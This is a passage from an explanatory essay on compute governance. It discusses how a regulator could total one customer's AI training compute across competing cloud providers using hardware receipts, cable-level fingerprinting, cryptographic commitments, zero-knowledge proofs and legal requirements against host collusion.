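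Such methods are increasingly needed because splitting a training run across clouds is becoming easier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024 on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. According to the paper, providers are likely to have difficulty detecting a split run without sharing information.

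Recent technical research has mostly addressed the separate problem of checking what the chips in a data center did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways for governments to check each other's large-scale AI work while keeping models and code secret. These range from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, and many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested.

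*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closest to a total across providers. It proposes a secure processor alongside each AI chip that would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. If Larkfield trained half of a model at A and the rest at B, the receipts could move with the model, and their sum would be the model's total FLOP. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might miss a large training run disguised as mostly serving users. The receipts would prevent a developer from disguising a run this way.

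The receipts would count the compute behind one model, not everything a customer ran. The hardware they need is also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Devices on the cables into and out of a data center would record hashes of everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand some of the original data and check it against the hashes.

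No tested protocol seems to exist yet for adding up one customer's compute across rival clouds. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed privacy-preserving verification as an open challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggested a sharing platform in 2026 but did not specify how it would protect the figures. The arithmetic is well understood, though, so a pilot would mainly test the organizational arrangements.

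### What cryptography can't fix

If B enters zero instead of 12.4, the total falls to 24.9 and the answer is no. The protocol has still run correctly, but nobody can tell that B's figure is false.

A commitment makes such a lie easier to prove later. Before the calculation, B combines its figure with a long random number, hashes the result and sends the hash to the regulator. The random number stops anyone from finding the figure by hashing every plausible value. An auditor can later demand the figure and the random number, check that they produce the same hash, and compare the figure with B's bills. The protocol also has to check that B used the same figure in the calculation.

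B could go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that its figure follows from a set of signed bills without revealing the bills. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce, though adding up a month's bills is a small job. If B leaves Larkfield's contract out of the bills, however, the proof will be valid but the total will be wrong. To detect the omission, the regulator would need outside evidence, such as the number of chips B has installed.

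Secrecy also makes poor record matching harder to correct. If B has registered its customer as LF Research Inc. without Larkfield's number, an exact comparison won't link the records. A person could investigate, but without the totals they wouldn't know which doubtful links would change a customer's tier. The protocol could identify those links in secret and reveal only those pairs of records. That would require more programming, and each revealed pair would disclose something about the customer.

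A protocol can count only the providers that take part, so the law has to require participation. It also has to permit the calculation. For one study, Estonia's data protection authority decided that the hosts were not processing personal data and needed no permit, but explaining the method to everyone involved took several months. A later legal analysis reached the same conclusion about that study but gave no general guidance, because each new project would need its own review. The Bank for International Settlements warns that encrypted data are not necessarily anonymous, since whoever has the key may be able to identify the people in the data.

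The Estonian software protected the data only if the hosts followed the protocol and didn't pool their pieces, so the hosts promised in a contract not to collude. Rival cloud companies hosting one another's data would have a stronger motive to break such a promise. A compute law should therefore require at least one host to be an organization that sells no compute, and should set penalties for collusion.
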